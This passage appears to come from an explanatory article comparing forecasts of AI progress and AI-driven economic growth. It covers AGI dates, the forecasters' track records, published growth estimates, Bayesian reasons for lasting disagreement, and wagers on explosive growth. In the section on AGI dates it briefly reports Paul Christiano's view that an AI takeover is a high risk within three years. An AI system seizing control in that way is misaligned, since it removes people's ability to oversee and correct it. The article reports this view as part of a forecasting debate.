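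*AI 2040*, a sequel to the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, goes as far as Musk did. It describes growth of 50 per cent in 2032 and an average of 100 per cent through 2037, while employment falls to 12 per cent. In this scenario, which *AI 2040* does not present as the most likely future, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. The commentator James Pethokoukis, in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, accepts that superintelligence could come soon but finds the scenario's economics absurd.

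Moll and Imas are on the other side, with their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent. The economist John Quiggin doubts that the technology itself is close. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he compares superhuman AI to fusion power and puts it 20 years away. Most of the piece is a review of Kurzweil that he wrote in 2005, which contrasted fast progress in computing with slow progress nearly everywhere else. For example, Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin. The contrast was a good guide to the next two decades, in which US growth stayed near 2 per cent. But no AI system could do research in 2005, and research by AI is now the main reason to expect the slower fields to speed up.

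Not all technologists expect a boom soon. Ege Erdil led the work on Epoch AI's GATE model, but his own median date for US growth above 5 per cent is around 2055 to 2060, according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. He thinks AI has made slow progress at acting independently, using common sense and handling physical tasks, and that these abilities are harder to build than skill at mathematics or programming. Astra's results since then weaken his argument about acting independently more than his argument about physical tasks.

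### Dates for AGI

Predicting when AGI will arrive, or warning that it is dangerous, is different from forecasting economic growth. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Such a takeover could come before AI had added much to GDP, so someone could agree with Christiano and still expect no economic boom.

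The dates are hard to compare because the forecasts don't all refer to the same thing. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compares three of them. The *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 but does not define it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who helped write *AI 2027*, expects an "automated coder" that can take over the programming at an AI company in 2028. LEAP's median date for AGI is 2050, but it defines AGI as AI that beats the top tenth of human experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. Kokotajlo and the LEAP panel could both be right, because an AI that can take over programming might still perform poorly in other fields, such as law.

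LEAP's definition also shows why growth could lag behind AGI. AGI that cost five times as much as a person would replace very few workers. If its cost then fell by two-thirds each year, roughly the recent rate for language models, it would match a person's cost after about a year and a half. Most firms would have no reason to begin the slow work of reorganising until then.

Older surveys show how much the wording of a question can change the answer. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading venues. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), their median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents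 had no settled view. The median for tasks had also moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 eight years later. Neither 2024 median is a good guide to what researchers think now.

### Who has been right so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and took part in the LEAP panel, compares past forecasts with what happened. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table gives some of his comparisons. His own two forecasts were more optimistic than most.

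| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
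| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd is not neutral, since he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But most of these comparisons are easy to check, and other evidence supports the same conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups in its 2022 tournament had underestimated progress on three earlier tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

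Todd thinks AI company leaders did better, since things they expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, counted only one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and Musk's that it would be smarter than any person by the end of that year. Five predictions are too few for a success rate to mean much, and the site deliberately picks the loudest ones. Still, both forecasts fit Todd's view that leaders were right about the direction but too early with the date.

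Past forecasts don't yet show which camp is better at predicting the economy. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Musk, an exception, forecast double-digit growth, which looks very likely to be wrong. The good record of AI company leaders is therefore in forecasting AI itself, and there is no reason to assume that their growth forecasts are only a year late. Economists have a good record of forecasting growth, but from years when AI could do much less than it can today.

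The forecasts of AI progress in the March survey were probably too low, then. But if we raise the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 50 per cent and keep the economists' growth figures for each case, expected growth rises by only about 0.3 percentage points. These forecasts would imply a boom only if the economists had also underestimated how much rapid progress would raise growth.

### Why the forecasters disagree

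Karger and his colleagues also found that most of the variation in long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how soon it would arrive. Cunningham had argued instead that economists predict modest growth because they don't expect AGI soon.

Cunningham and the economists may be talking about different things. Cunningham's AGI can do every task, including physical ones, whereas AI in the rapid scenario surpasses people at most tasks. An economist could therefore accept the rapid scenario, forecast 3.5 per cent growth because of weak links, and still agree with Cunningham about full automation. Asking economists about AI that can do every task would test his claim better.

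The same confusion affects published growth estimates. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates from 2023 to 2025, and the table shows some of the range.

| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 points | Firms profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks |
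| OECD, 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 points | AI cuts costs by 30% on the tasks it helps with |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 0.68 to 1.3 points | Acemoglu's method with other inputs, or a repeat of earlier technology booms |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | 1.5 points | AI could do up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | 18 points | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE, 2025 | 30 points | Enough computing power can automate any task |

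The upper rows are estimates of what AI tools of about 2023 would add once firms adopted them, while the bottom two describe an economy in which machines can do everything, so someone could believe both the first and last rows. Cunningham quotes Erdil, the last row's lead author, as saying that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30 per cent over the next ten years.

The low estimates also agree partly because they share inputs. The Penn Wharton estimate and an IMF estimate for Europe both use Acemoglu's figure of 23 per cent for the share of exposed tasks worth automating, and the IMF estimate also uses his figures for exposure and cost savings. Aghion and Bunel kept his formula but read the evidence on each input differently, and their median estimate was almost ten times as high as his. The low estimates are therefore much weaker evidence than several independent ones would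 be.

Besiroglu, who argued for explosive growth in the debate with Clancy, thinks economists' habits partly explain why they disagree with AI experts. In a talk summarised in almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, he said that economists tend to study what happens when an existing technology becomes cheaper and spreads. That method could miss the effects of an entirely new ability. His explanation fits most rows of the table well, but not the work of Korinek, an economist whose models go well beyond existing tools.

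Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, suspects that AI experts forecast higher growth partly because they are "talking your own book", or promoting what they have invested in. AI company employees often own shares that a boom would make far more valuable. But nearly half of the AI experts in the March survey were policy researchers, and the group's overall forecast for 2025–29 was the same as the economists'. Self-interest explains a chief executive's speech better than it explains the gap between 3.5 and 5.3 per cent in the rapid case. It also can't explain why the people with most to gain from hype made some of the better forecasts of AI progress.

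#### Starting beliefs

Clancy, the sceptic in that debate, proposes a different explanation in his essay *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, August 2026). The essay begins with the institute's 2022 tournament, whose organisers asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15 per cent in at least one year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 per cent and the median AI expert 25 per cent. Participants then read one another's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the AI experts' median was still 25 per cent and the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5 per cent.

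The institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed about AI. Each spent 20 to 80 hours on the project over two months, and had to summarise the other side's arguments until the other side was satisfied. Their forecasts still did not converge, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

Clancy concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, can produce either ordinary or explosive growth, depending on what its user assumes. When evidence is weak, people sensibly stay close to the beliefs they started with, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI. Economists have seen growth stay near 2 per cent through a series of great inventions, while AI researchers have seen AI repeatedly overcome its supposed limits.

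Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how far apart this can leave people. Suppose both groups see evidence that is three times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. Someone who started at 25 per cent moves to 50. Someone who started at 2.5 per cent moves only to about 7, and would need evidence 39 times as likely if explosive growth is coming to reach 50. Both have reasoned correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 22.5 percentage points to about 43.

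This explanation fits the tournament well and suggests why four years of rapid AI progress have not ended the argument. That progress is strong evidence about what AI can do but much weaker evidence about how an economy will use it, and Karger and his colleagues found that most of the disagreement was about the second question. Clancy's account is less convincing as a reason to leave the disagreement unresolved, because forecasters could agree in advance on results that would change their minds, such as several years of rising productivity growth in the industries that use AI most.

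### The bet on growth through 2033

Moll and four other people have bet on part of this disagreement. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records the terms they agreed to in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill staked 10,000 dollars against Moll's 40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked 25,000 dollars against 100,000 from Andrew Ho.

MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level recorded up to a year before that quarter. If output per person fell by 10 per cent in a recession and then returned to its previous peak, it would have grown by 11 per cent, but none of that growth would count. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and nobody has to set money aside. If MacAskill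 wins, Moll's money goes to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

At odds of 4 to 1, MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20 per cent, and Moll's side profits if it is below. We can't infer anyone's exact estimate from the odds, since Moll might put the chance at 15 per cent or at 1 per cent. A dollar would matter less to the winners in an economy growing that fast, so Albanie and Cohen, who would keep their winnings, may need to think the chance is somewhat above 20 per cent for the bet to be worthwhile.

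The 15 per cent threshold is much higher than the growth required for Clark's claim that AI will be the largest driver. If output per person grew by 14 per cent a year for seven years, it would reach 2.5 times its starting level and AI would almost certainly be the largest driver of growth, yet Moll would win. He would also win if the boom began in 2034. But growth as fast as in Anthropic's extreme scenario would probably be enough for MacAskill to win, even after allowing for population growth. That scenario involves no singularity, so a win for MacAskill would not prove that one had begun.

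Explosive growth by 2033 would also be stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance under one theory and a 35 per cent chance under another, and we start out thinking the two theories equally likely. If the growth happens, we should put about 88 per cent on the second theory. If it doesn't, we should put only about 59 per cent on the first, because that result was likely under both theories. If Moll won, we also wouldn't know whether AGI had failed to arrive, firms had been slow to use it, or governments had held it back.

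An earlier bet covers some of what this one leaves out. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between Matthew Barnett, who expects AGI to speed up growth, and the sceptic Ted Sanders. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy use rises more than 30 per cent above its previous yearly peak in a single year. The energy condition covers a boom in factories and data centres that GDP fails to capture. The bet runs until January 2043, so it would also include a boom that started just after Moll had won his bet.
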